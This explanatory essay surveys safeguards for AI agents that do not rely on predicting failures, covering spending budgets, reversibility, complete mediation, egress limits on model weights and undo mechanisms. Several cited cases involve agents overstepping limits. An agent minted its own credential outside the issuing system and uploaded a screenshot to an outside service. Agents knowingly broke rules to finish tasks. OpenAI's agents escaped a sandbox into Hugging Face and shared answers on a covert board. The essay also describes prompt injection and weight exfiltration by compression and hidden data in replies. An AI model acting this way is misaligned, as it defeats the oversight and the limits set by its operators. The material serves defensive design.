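# Safeguards for AI agents that do not depend on predicting how they will fail

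## What these safeguards are and how to judge them

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps, together with the software that runs it. Companies use agents to write code, maintain servers, answer customers and buy supplies, often for hours without a person approving each step. Agents with this much freedom can do damage. Failure-agnostic safeguards limit the harm without relying on a list of the specific failures they must stop. They set bounds, such as a spending limit the agent cannot exceed, a network it cannot leave, or a record it cannot permanently erase. A different approach is to list bad acts in advance and build a filter that recognises them.

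A company might use an agent to compare quotes, place orders and update its database of suppliers, stock and invoices. The agent might order the same pallet of paper forty times because a confirmation page failed to load, or it might pay a forged invoice. If the payment system refuses to spend more than €20,000 a month, the company can lose no more than that in a month from either mistake, even if whoever set the cap foresaw neither.

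Blocklists and misuse classifiers, by contrast, can be useful but depend on someone having imagined the failure. A blocklist refuses whatever appears on a list of forbidden items, and a misuse classifier is a model that judges whether an action looks harmful. *AgentDoG* (2026), for example, describes a guardrail with a taxonomy of failure modes that runs from over-privileged actions to misleading text. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against blocking known bad phrases because an attacker has endless ways to reword them. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) describe the general problem in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They call preventing all unauthorised use a "negative kind of requirement", and proving that a system meets it means showing that its designers anticipated every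 possible threat.

Older engineering has safeguards that do not depend on predicting how a system will fail. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives the examples of a pressure relief valve, which opens at a set pressure whatever caused the rise, and a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop by gravity when active control fails.

A rule is failure-agnostic if it sets a boundary on what the agent may do instead of prohibiting a particular mistake. "Only approved suppliers may receive orders" prevents many mistakes that nobody wrote down, while "Never cancel a flight that the passenger has already flown" prevents only one. Writing a rule in ordinary code does not make it failure-agnostic, since a blocklist is ordinary code too.

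### What someone still has to foresee

The designer of such a safeguard must still foresee what could be harmed, though not how, and choose the quantity, boundary or condition to protect. The safeguard does nothing for whatever the designer leaves out. For example, a €20,000 spending cap doesn't stop the purchasing agent from deleting every invoice in the database or mailing the supplier list to a competitor, because neither action costs anything.

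Microsoft describes an incident with its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. The agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it found a free text-recognition service on the public internet and sent the screenshot there. This was a test image, but the agent could have sent a customer's screenshot the same way. A limit on outgoing traffic would have stopped the upload, while a spending cap or a guard against deletion would not.

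Some stakes are also hard to turn into a check. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) works through the example of a purchasing agent much like the one above. Software can enforce a list of approved vendors, or a requirement for human approval above €5,000, because the rule is precise and the relevant facts are available before the order is sent. A requirement that the agent rank suppliers fairly meets neither condition, so Koch leaves it to design, audit and human review. Moon and Varshney likewise say their method cannot guarantee truthfulness.

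*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent safety and security. It found that 61% stated no requirements and another 24% gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. In three benchmarks with requirements precise enough to test, code could enforce 93 of 126 requirements (74%), and nearly all of those needed only simple checks. The 74% is a rough guide, because a language model had written the policy for one of the three. Still, the findings suggest that a clear statement of what to protect is often what is missing.

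The mechanisms fall into seven families:

- A budget caps a running total, such as money, tool calls or bytes sent.
- Reversibility means arranging the work so that someone can undo or offset what the agent did, as far as the kind of effect allows.
- A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what the agent's code can reach.
- An invariant is a condition that must stay true at every step, whatever the agent does; for the purchasing agent, one might be that no payment goes out without a matching order.
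- A tripwire is a condition that normal work should not meet, such as the use of a fake administrator password, and meeting it triggers an alarm or a halt.
- A halt stops the agent, for instance when a measured quantity crosses a threshold.
- A side-effect penalty is a term in the agent's own objective that discourages changes its task does not require.

Designs usually combine several of these safeguards. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes budgets, narrowly scoped credentials, sandboxes and rollback among the core components of an agent. Most research has focused on other problems, though. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. Two thirds dealt with weaknesses in how agents take in information, and 4.7% with weaknesses at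 the point where they act. Papers on attacks outnumbered papers on defences by 3.9 to 1.

### Mistaken, manipulated and adversarial agents

A safeguard that holds in one situation may fail in another, and three situations need separate treatment.

In the mildest case, the agent is merely mistaken. Microsoft had instructed its agent to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent matched this to a remembered situation in which shutting down had been safe, and went ahead with the shutdown. It had the authority to do so, and no outsider had interfered.

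In the second situation, an outsider steers the agent through prompt injection, which means planting text in what the agent reads so that it follows the outsider's instructions. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate. For the purchasing agent, the hidden line might be an instruction in a supplier's invoice to pay a new bank account. This weakness comes from how language models work. A model receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so nothing in it marks the invoice as data, whereas a database can keep commands and data apart.

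Models have become much harder to fool. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic measured no successful attacks on the later Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a broader test. These rates are low, but an attacker can try many times. At 0.5% per attempt, a thousand poisoned invoices would yield five successes on average.

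A limit outside the model applies to a command whether it results from a mistake or an injection. Microsoft writes that by the time anything executes, "a hallucinated command and an injected one are the same command." Hong and colleagues give the example of a rule that refunds above $50 require approval, which guards against both honest errors and attacks.

In the third situation the agent is adversarial, meaning that it works against the safeguard, whatever its reason. The reason can simply be to finish a task. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could not finish without breaking a rule in an internal document, such as one against paying a claim under fraud review. Without any push to finish, the agents broke the rule in 32.2% of runs. The figure rose to 43.6% when the software told them to see the task through and sent them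 back to work if they stopped early. Ignorance of the rule explains few of these violations, since 98.3% came after the agent's tools had displayed it. In 89% of a sample of violations, the agent had first written the rule down in its reasoning. Agents often used an emergency option when its conditions were not met. Rates ranged from 1.0% to 89.7% across models, and the only way to comply was to leave the task unfinished, so these are not rates for everyday work. They do show that an agent can knowingly break a rule just to finish the job. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) found that a push to persist raised violations in every model tested. Violations fell again when a user asked the basis of each action, but not when the user was silent or agreeable.

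An intruder's capability matters separately from their intent. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate this with a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. It may be adequate against an intruder typing guesses at a terminal, but an intruder with the same goal and a computer that tries a million guesses a second could try them all in under half a second.

An agent with no hostile purpose may also get past a control simply because it can. When the login credential of Microsoft's agent expired during an early test, the agent obtained a new one without using the system that was supposed to issue credentials. The agent could read that system's code. A weaker model would probably have reported an error. So evidence that a limit contains mistakes, or contains a weak agent, is little evidence that it would contain a strong agent with a reason to get past it. Saltzer and Schroeder did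 not count features that only prevent mistakes as security.

Moon and Varshney offer a guarantee that does not depend on how capable the AI is, provided that every external effect passes through the software they checked. They assume the AI may attempt any action, and give a machine-checked proof that the software around it allows only effects that comply with the policy. Because the proof covers every possible action, it holds however cleverly the AI chooses among them. But it does not cover flaws in the operating system, the sandbox or the hardware, and a more capable agent is more likely to find one. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found ways out of a supposedly isolated test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

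### Three principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting information in shared computers, and three of them underlie most of the safeguards for agents.

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs. The purchasing agent needs to read supplier records and add orders, but it doesn't need permission to delete tables. The principle is failure-agnostic because it limits the damage any error can do. To apply it, a designer only has to work out what the task requires, which is usually easier than working out what could go wrong.

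Complete mediation requires every action to pass through an enforcement point, where software outside the model allows, refuses or records it. Saltzer and Schroeder extend the requirement to startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when the usual checks may not be running. Microsoft found that its own system lacked complete mediation, because when one tool blocked an action, the agent could still take it through another channel that skipped the check.

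A system with fail-safe defaults refuses an action unless a rule permits it. The argument for this design is that it makes mistakes in the rules easier to notice. If a company keeps a list of approved vendors and a clerk forgets to add a legitimate supplier, an order fails and somebody soon complains. If the company instead keeps a list of banned vendors and the clerk leaves out a fraudulent one, the payment goes through and nobody notices.

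The three principles have not been adopted equally. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege had become a staple of security practice while complete mediation had "failed to thrive". The US standards agency NIST still lists a strict form of complete mediation called the reference monitor, a mechanism that is tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. But according to CSF Tools' *AC-25*, none of NIST's standard sets of controls includes it, not even the set for high-impact systems. Complete mediation is more pressing when an agent can reach the same result through several tools.

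### Why a prompt is not an enforcement point

The easiest way to limit an agent is to state the limit in its prompt, such as "Do not spend more than €5,000 without approval." A good model will usually comply, but if it doesn't, nothing stops its output from reaching the payment system. The instruction is only part of the text that influences the model's next action, along with the task, the invoices and anything an outsider has planted in them.

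When Hong and colleagues gave agents enforceable rules only in the prompt, the agents broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the set-up. Moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut the violation rate on one benchmark from 52% to 20%. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites a more direct comparison for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Agents made unauthorised calls at rates of 48.5% to 68.5% when the prompt was the only restraint, and 4% to 37% when the prompt listed the permitted tools. The rate was zero when software outside the model removed the forbidden tools.

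An agent can also lose its instructions partway through a task. When a long task exceeds the amount of text a model can take in at once, the surrounding software replaces the history with a summary, which may leave out the limits the agent was given. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 simulated tasks, independently varying the pressure to finish, whether the summary kept the limits, and whether a forbidden action was technically possible. When the summary dropped the limits and the action was possible, agents violated the limits in 55% of runs. When no forbidden action was possible, they never did, even if the summary had dropped the limits. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) describes a less noticeable problem, in which agents become less likely to obey prohibitions over a long session but keep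 following instructions to do something. An agent that still produces every required phrase can therefore look obedient after it has stopped obeying the prohibitions.

Ying and colleagues also found evidence that prompts can work. When they put the limits back where the agent could see them, violations fell to zero, even though the forbidden action was still available. Lee and colleagues' agents, however, broke rules they had just read. The results probably differ because Ying and colleagues always left a permitted way to finish the task, and Lee and colleagues never did. Even when the user stated the rule in the instruction itself, the persistent agents in *Unfinished-Bench* broke it in 8.5% of runs. Written limits seem to work well when an agent can obey them and still finish its task. They are worth having because they reduce how often an agent tries a forbidden action, but they don't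 determine what happens when it does try.

### Four questions

The definitions and principles above reduce to four questions that one can put to any of the seven mechanisms.

1. Does every action pass through it? If the purchasing agent can also pay by a stored card on a supplier's website, a cap in the payment system covers only part of the spending. A mistaken agent may never stumble on the gap. An outsider who knows of it can direct the agent there, and an adversarial agent may go looking.

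2. Can the agent alter it? A spending counter in a file that the agent can edit is a note, not a limit. After the credential incident, Microsoft moved the code that its model writes into separate virtual machines, each with its own operating-system kernel, and kept the software that sets policy and issues credentials outside them.

3. Does the measured quantity track the harm? Money tracks the harm of overbuying fairly well. It tracks the harm of a corrupted database hardly at all, and a count of database commands does little better, since one command can erase a table and ten thousand can be routine updates. An agent working against the limit can also keep the number low while the damage grows.

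4. What useful work does it block? The cost is sometimes nil. Hong and colleagues found that their checks in code left task completion unchanged or improved it, perhaps because a refusal tells the agent to try something else. Blunter limits cost more. Microsoft currently lets its agent read freely, holds every change for human approval and blocks deletions. It calls this arrangement safe, but notes that it treats every change alike, and that a person who must approve each meaningful step is still operating the system "one click at a time". Koch expects people to bypass controls that make an agent unusable, and a limit that staff have switched off protects nothing.

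## Limits on spending, actions and outgoing data

A budget can cap money, tool calls, bytes sent, expected loss or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and that providers bill for). A budget that can block an action before it takes effect works in five steps. Suppose the purchasing agent has $20,000 for the month and is about to order roughly $3,000 worth of paper.

1. Meter: software outside the model keeps the running total. So far the agent has spent $15,000.
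2. Estimate: the software works out the most that the order could cost. With shipping, that is $3,400.
3. Reserve: $15,000 + $3,400 is less than $20,000, so the software sets the $3,400 aside. If the agent proposes a second order for $2,000 a moment later, only $1,600 is left and the software refuses it.
4. Commit: the order goes out, and the supplier charges $3,150.
5. Refund: the software records $3,150 as spent and returns the other $250 to the budget.

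Sometimes the connection drops after an agent sends an order, and it is unclear whether the supplier received it. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, releases the amount reserved for an operation only if the operation certainly never started. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, the software charges the full reserved amount. A helper agent's charges also count against the budgets of all the agents above it, so an agent can't get more to spend by starting helpers.

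Only a cumulative cap limits how much an agent can spend in total. A per-action cap of $500 stops a single $50,000 order but allows a hundred orders of $500. A rate limit of ten orders a minute slows those hundred orders but still lets them all through.

### Two bounds on the loss

Many safeguards are reactive: an alarm notices that something is wrong, and then somebody or something stops the agent. Suppose the agent acts *r* times a minute and each action does *h* dollars of harm. If the alarm takes *T*₁ minutes to go off and stopping the agent takes another *T*₂, the agent acts *r* × (*T*₁ + *T*₂) times before it stops. The loss can therefore reach

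*r* × *h* × (*T*₁ + *T*₂).

With reserve before commit, the software gives each action a charge and refuses any action that would take the total of charges above the budget *B*. If no action does more harm than its charge, then

total harm ≤ total charges ≤ *B*.

Suppose an agent makes 10 bad payments a minute at $500 each. If noticing the problem takes 30 minutes and stopping the agent takes another 5, the loss is 10 × $500 × 35 = $175,000. A $20,000 spending cap would block further payments after the first 40, which take four minutes. Without the cap, an alarm would have to detect the problem and stop the agent within those four minutes to keep the loss as low.

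If the agent works twice as fast, or the company runs two of them, the reactive loss doubles to $350,000, while the shared cap still holds the loss at $20,000. A per-action cap bounds *h* and a rate limit bounds *r*, so both make an alarm more useful. With one payment a minute, for example, the same 35 minutes would cost $17,500. But neither limit controls how long detection takes, which may depend on whether anyone is awake.

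Most budgets also reset. A cap of $20,000 a month allows $40,000 over two months if nobody notices the problem, so a budget gives people more time to detect a problem but doesn't replace detection. The second bound holds only if the charges are high enough, and budgets tend to fail because the charges are too low.

### Budget overruns in deployed agents

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents cost their users more than intended. The cases involve 21 software frameworks for building agents. In the most expensive case, a user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending. Another user spent $235 in four days because Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, kept looping as it summarised its own history. Developers often fixed the faults within days, but Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before at least one user had paid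 for it.

Overruns clearly recur across independent projects, but the catalogue can't show how common they are. Khan selected projects partly because they had the problem, and nobody counted the runs that stayed within budget. The selection started from agent projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with at least 1,000 stars, and Khan kept those that offered some kind of budget setting or had an issue whose title reported runaway costs. Searches for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway" produced 167 candidate reports, of which Khan kept 110: 63 overruns, 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 feature requests and 5 borderline cases. As a check, Khan looked at 20 popular projects chosen without the cost keywords and found qualifying reports in 12 of them, though only one person classified those reports.

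Eleven of the 110 entries involve an agent that hands work to several others at once. Khan reproduced the fault with three sub-agents sharing a cap of 0.060 cents, each making one model call that cost 0.023 cents. In the faulty version, each sub-agent checked the balance, made its call and then recorded the cost. In all 30 runs, all three checked the balance before any had recorded a cost, so all three made their calls and together spent 0.069 cents. Khan then added a lock, which lets only one sub-agent at a time check the balance and reserve money, and none of 30 runs with the lock exceeded the cap. The settings made the model nearly deterministic, so the test shows how the fault works but gives little evidence of how often it would occur elsewhere.

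Khan also wrote a version in the programming language Rust, whose compiler rejects code that tries to spend the same budget twice. This version kept to the cap no better than an ordinary counter with a lock, but it removes the risk that a programmer forgets the lock. Code outside the library can still bypass it, so it would not stop an adversarial agent that could run such code.

Many existing controls measure the wrong thing or measure it too late. Khan tested five common controls on a task that made an agent retry repeatedly, and all five let spending exceed the two-cent cap in every run. Three counted steps or turns instead of money. In a related test, such counters let spending reach almost 14 times the cap. The other two tracked money but checked the total only after each call returned, so they always allowed one call too many. An extra model call costs little, but a single extra order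 from the purchasing agent could be the entire loss.

Checking a call against a spending limit in advance requires an estimate of its cost, and a safe estimate leaves part of the budget unused. Khan's default method reserves four to six times what a call actually costs. In a trial with a five-cent cap, the software completed 22 tasks and refused 18, although it had spent only 4.04 cents. More precise estimates are possible, but they add a delay of roughly one to two seconds per call.

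A call to a reasoning model can cost more than the software reserved for it. Before answering, these models generate tokens that the user never sees but still pays for. Khan found that the usual limit on output length does not cover these tokens, so the bound on spending no longer holds. Initial estimates for such models have been wrong by a factor of ten. Khan therefore recommends relying first on the provider's own limits on reasoning and using the budget as a second safeguard.

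### One budget for many agents

Even if every agent stays within its own cap, the company can lose far more in total than it meant to risk. To prevent this, *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes a shared budget measured in expected permanent loss. For each purchase, the software charges the budget a high estimate of what the company would still lose after cancelling, returning or reselling whatever it can. The real loss should exceed this estimate only 5% of the time. In the paper's simulation, the estimate comes to 52% of the purchase price, while the average loss is 25%.

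When an agent proposes an action, a pricing service outside the model sets the charge *c*. The software then looks at three accounts, belonging to the agent, the workflow it is part of and the whole company. It refuses the action if, for any of the three,

reserved + committed + *c* > *B*,

where *B* is that account's budget. Otherwise it adds *c* to the reserved amount in all three accounts. The check and the update happen as one indivisible step, which prevents the fault that Khan reproduced. Later the software confirms the reservation if the action went ahead, or cancels it if not.

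Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated fifty purchasing agents working for a company willing to risk $250,000 in a trading day. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, subject to a rate limit, and the median order was about $15,000. At each of 1,000 time steps, an agent had a 0.05% chance of proposing an order. During a burst of 50 steps, set off by news of a price rise, the chance rose to 5%. These figures imply about 24 proposed orders in normal steps and 125 in the burst.

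With only individual caps, the agents' losses exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit. With the shared budget, losses stayed within the limit in every run, averaging 0.48 times the limit. To illustrate the 0.48 figure with round numbers, a $20,000 order carries a charge of $10,400, so 24 such orders fit within the $250,000 limit. They lose $5,000 each on average, or $120,000 in total, which is 0.48 times the limit.

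Individual caps were enough with ten agents, but the loss reached 9.7 times the limit with two hundred and 48 times with a thousand. The shared budget kept losses within the limit at every fleet size. The figure of 48 follows from the set-up, because the simulation kept the limit at $250,000 while a thousand agents lost twenty times as much as fifty. A company with a thousand agents would probably accept more risk than one with fifty, but individual caps alone don't stop the total loss from growing with the number of agents.

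The shared budget also resisted order-splitting, in which an attacker who controls some of the agents breaks one large transfer into many small ones. Individual caps let the full $1.5 million through. The shared budget let through $459,000, however small the pieces were, because the charge depends on the amount at risk, not the number of transfers. Capping each agent at 5% of the budget reduced that amount to $200,000.

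Mohammadi and Bindschaedler compared the budget with a circuit breaker, an automatic halt that triggers once the measured loss reaches the limit. When the breaker received information instantly, losses ended at 1.03 times the limit. With a delay of 50 steps, they reached 2.2 times the limit, hardly better than the 2.4 times reached with no breaker. The burst also lasted 50 steps, so most of the loss had occurred before the breaker responded.

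The budget mostly restricts sudden demand. It admitted all routine orders before the burst but only 14% of the orders in the burst. Some of the refusals would be harmful, since buying early may be sensible when prices are about to rise. Once the budget had run out, even routine orders had to wait for the next refill. An attacker could therefore use up the budget on purpose to block legitimate orders. Separate budgets for each workflow limit the disruption. When one workflow misbehaved, capping it at 60% of the company budget let a neighbouring workflow complete 89% of its work instead of 48%. People can also approve extra orders. In the simulation, a limited number of approvals restored 93% of activity after the burst and added $75,000 of risk that somebody had knowingly accepted.

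All of these results assume correct charges. When the charges were halved, the company exceeded its limit in 32% of runs. When colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable, the budget let through $1.0 million and failed in 77% of runs. The proposed defence has trusted software classify each action by its tool and request, and charges anything the software can't classify at the highest matching rate. This defence depends on people writing and auditing the classifications well.

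Losses that occur together are harder to deal with. If many agents buy the same goods at once, the company may be unable to resell any of them. In runs where the recoverable share fell from 75% to 25% during the burst, the company exceeded its limit 59% of the time, even though the ledger showed it within budget. In the round-number example, the 24 orders would now lose $15,000 each, or $360,000 in total. Raising the charges during the burst helps only if the software detects the burst very quickly. With a delay of five steps, the company still exceeded its limit in 39% of runs, and with a delay of ten steps the correction made no difference.

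Prompt injection can produce the same pattern, because many agents may read the same poisoned document. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public agent benchmarks. When agents working on different tasks met the same planted instruction, an average of 84% of them took the same external action. These were benchmark agents, and newer models resist injection much better, but it is still unsafe to treat each agent's loss as independent. The budget guarantees that total charges stay within the limit, but it can guarantee the same for total losses only if someone has foreseen how the losses are connected.

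### Capping outgoing data to protect model weights

AI companies use a similar limit to protect their models' weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The files are very large, so a limit on outgoing data makes them slow to copy.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* says these include "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. If somebody tries to send out the weights, the unusual volume of traffic should raise an alarm, and the company can then block it. Anthropic aims to lower the limit enough that stealing the weights before anyone notices becomes very difficult, even for an intruder who has taken over much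 of the system.

The time needed to transfer a model's weights is their size divided by the speed of the connection. Two terabytes take about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, 2.3 days at 10 megabytes a second, and 23 days at 1 megabyte a second. Limiting the rate does not cap the total, so the reactive bound applies, and the stolen amount can reach the permitted rate multiplied by the time needed to detect and stop the transfer. But part of a model is worth far less than the whole, so the defence works if the company stops the transfer before it is complete.

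Anthropic kept the measure as its models improved. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says the controls make stealing "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. ASL-3 security is not meant to stop state attackers with new methods of intrusion or insiders with lasting access. In April, Anthropic described the controls in the same words for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, and noted that this model is occasionally given relatively sensitive internal access. The August edition revised the appendix on weight security, and according to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), offensive hacking was the main reason for changes across the document. The February and April descriptions don't give the speed limit, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take.

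Two things weaken the bound. One is compression. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, point out that a thief can accept much heavier compression than a company that needs to run the model quickly, because the thief can repair the damage later with some extra training. They estimate the time needed for a theft as

*T* = (size of the weights × fraction left after compression) ÷ (data an intruder can send out per day).

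One paper considers an intruder who steals a model's weights by hiding them in ordinary replies to users. The model has 1.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 3.6 terabytes. If the replies contain only text, the paper's assumptions allow about 0.6 gigabytes a day, and the theft takes 6,000 days. Compressing the weights to 1/32 of their size reduces this to 188 days. If users also receive one image a day on average, the same compression reduces the time from 118 days to under 4. If the chance of detection is 0.1% per day, compression raises the chance of an undetected theft in the text-only case from 0.2% to 83%.

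There is little evidence that a large model can be compressed that far. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to about one sixteenth of its size, and its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. Compressing a model with 7 billion parameters to about a tenth of its size lowered the score from 70.5% to 48.5%, although the repair training was much shorter. They suggest that larger models may compress even better, but they base this on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals, not on full tests of what the models can do. A careful defender would still assume that the model could be compressed into a much smaller file than the one on the server.

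The other weakness is that a company serving a model to the public can't set the limit below what it needs to send customers their replies. According to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, this traffic is often hundreds of gigabytes a day. If it were a terabyte a day, an intruder who could use all of it could send out a one-terabyte model in a day.

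One proposal is to check what the replies contain as well as how much data leaves. A separate trusted server repeats the model's calculation with the same random numbers to test whether the model would have produced that reply. Small differences between computers mean that the match is never perfect, so an intruder could still hide some data in the replies. In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, the check limited this hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic. A theft that would otherwise take one day would then take more than 200 days, and by that time the stolen model may have lost much of its value. The check assumes that the trusted server is secure, and it does not cover a model that reveals its own weights as part of its normal output.

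### Limiting how long an agent may try

A budget can also cap the number of tokens an agent may use on a task. Evidence on whether this prevents misbehaviour comes from the July 2026 tests during which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents had to exploit software vulnerabilities, and some searched their surroundings for other ways to get the answers. They found a shared file service and used it as a message board.

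According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%). Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. OpenAI also varied how much reasoning agents could do and found that those allowed to work longer were more likely to probe their sandbox and eventually join the board.

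The finding gives some support to capping effort, since an agent that stops earlier has less time to turn to forbidden methods. But it doesn't show that long reasoning makes each step more dangerous. If every step carried the same small risk, the total risk would still rise with the number of steps, and a cap would reduce useful work along with misbehaviour. Agents also use more of their available effort on hard tasks, so the effects of difficulty and effort are hard to separate. An effort cap also would not have limited the group as a whole, because one agent could read on the board what another had worked out.

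Given the clustering on unsolved tasks, a company could limit agents more selectively. It could stop an agent that has made no progress for some time and let it report failure without penalty, while allowing more effort from agents that are making progress. This fits the *Unfinished-Bench* results, in which agents broke more rules when the software kept sending them back to tasks they could not properly finish. The company could also remove impossible tasks from its tests, though it can't always tell which ones are impossible.

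### When one action is enough

An effort cap lowers the chance of a harmful action but doesn't limit how much harm the action does. Any limit based on a count has this weakness when a single action that uses little of the limit, such as a command that erases a database, can do great harm. Similarly, a limit on outgoing data low enough to delay the theft of a two-terabyte model for weeks would still let a 20-byte password out immediately. An agent might erase a database or leak a password by accident. An outsider using prompt injection would aim for such actions, and so would an adversarial agent that knew the limits.

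The irreversibility budget is meant to close this gap by charging for expected harm, so deleting the database could exceed the whole budget and be blocked. This works where a company can put a price on the action beforehand. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that leaked data, lost service and a damaged reputation are hard to express in the same unit as money, and suggest that a company may need a separate budget for each. Even then, someone has to decide how much to charge for a leaked password, which depends on what the password opens.

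## Reversible actions, staged commits and undo

If a company can restore its database, it loses little when an agent erases it, even though no budget stopped the command. How much an undo can recover depends on the kind of effect:

- A reversible effect is one that someone can undo exactly. If the purchasing agent edits a file and the old version still exists, restoring that version puts everything back as it was.
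- A compensatable effect is one that a later action can offset, usually at a cost. The agent can cancel a refundable order for paper, but the supplier may keep a cancellation fee.
- An irreversible effect allows neither. Once a supplier has read an email, the agent can send an apology, but the supplier still knows what the first email contained.

A disclosed secret is irreversible because the company can't delete it from other people's computers and memories, or confirm that no copy remains. The company can make a leaked password useless by changing it, but it can't do the same for a leaked customer list. Changing the password prevents further harm but doesn't retrieve whatever an intruder has already copied.

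A simple safeguard would refuse every action that has no known undo. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. For each tool, a person writes down which action reverses it, under what conditions and with what loss. Before each call, software looks for a way to undo it, scores that way from 0 to 1 by its least reversible step, and refuses the call if the score is below 0.8. The test covered six models in three areas of customer service (airline, retail and telecoms), with 150 runs for each combination. Average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations. The two strongest models did worse in five of their six combinations, and one of them fell from 0.455 to 0.213 in retail. The scores measure completed work, not prevented harm, but they suggest that refusing hard-to-reverse actions blocks a lot of legitimate work. Most other designs eventually allow such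 actions but control when they happen.

### From snapshots to human approval

A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment. Restoring it discards all later work and brings back only what the snapshot included. The restore can also fail. Tokar (2026), in *A Backup You Haven't Restored Is Just a Hypothesis*, recounts how the software company GitLab lost its production database in 2017 and then discovered that several of its backup systems were unusable. GitLab recovered the data from a snapshot taken six hours earlier for a test environment. A second live copy is no substitute for a backup, because a deletion in one copy can spread to the other. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024), copies in several regions did not protect the fund, which kept its data only because it had a backup with another provider.

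A dry run shows what an action would do without doing it. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes how Google's Gemini CLI agent tried to create a folder and didn't notice that the command had failed. It then moved a user's files one by one to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. Running the same commands on a copy would have shown the files disappearing. But a dry run can't show how an outside party will respond, and its result may be out of date by the time the real action runs.

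Staging an effect means holding it back until it passes a check. The purchasing agent's email stays in an outbox, and cancelling it before it is sent does no harm. The drawback is that the agent may need a reply before it can continue.

With a delay window, the system accepts a command but carries it out later, for instance by keeping deleted data for 48 hours. Unlike a staged effect, which waits for approval, a delayed effect goes ahead unless somebody objects in time, so delay windows depend on detecting the problem before the window closes.

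Compensating actions have a standard form, the saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed in 1987 for database work too long to run as a single transaction. A saga divides the work into steps *T*₁, …, *T*ₙ, each with a compensating step *C*₁, …, *C*ₙ. If step *T*ₖ fails, the system runs *C*ₖ₋₁, then *C*ₖ₋₂, and so on back to *C*₁. If the agent orders paper, books a van and then finds that the warehouse is full, the system cancels the van and then the paper. Each step takes effect immediately, so other people may act on it before the cancellation arrives. A compensating step can also fail, and some actions, such as sending an email, have no compensating step.

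Human approval takes more of people's time than any other check, which is a reason to reserve it for irreversible steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many seem to switch from approving each step to watching the work. Watching is often enough for file edits, which the user can still reverse, but it does little for emails, which are sent before anyone can interrupt.

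### Atomix: separating execution from settlement

Most agent software treats an action as final as soon as the tool returns a result. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, separate running an action from settling it, which means making its effect permanent. Their software sits between the agent and its tools and groups actions that belong together into a transaction. Each transaction goes through four stages:

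1. Execute. A small adapter for each tool records what the call reads or changes and which class its effect belongs to. Reversible and compensatable calls run immediately. Irreversible calls wait, and the agent receives a message that they are in a queue. Some local changes, such as file writes, can wait too.
2. Seal. When all calls have finished or joined the queue, the software closes the transaction to further additions.
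3. Check. The software waits until no earlier work can still affect the same resources.
4. Settle. The software either commits the transaction, which releases the waiting calls, or aborts it.

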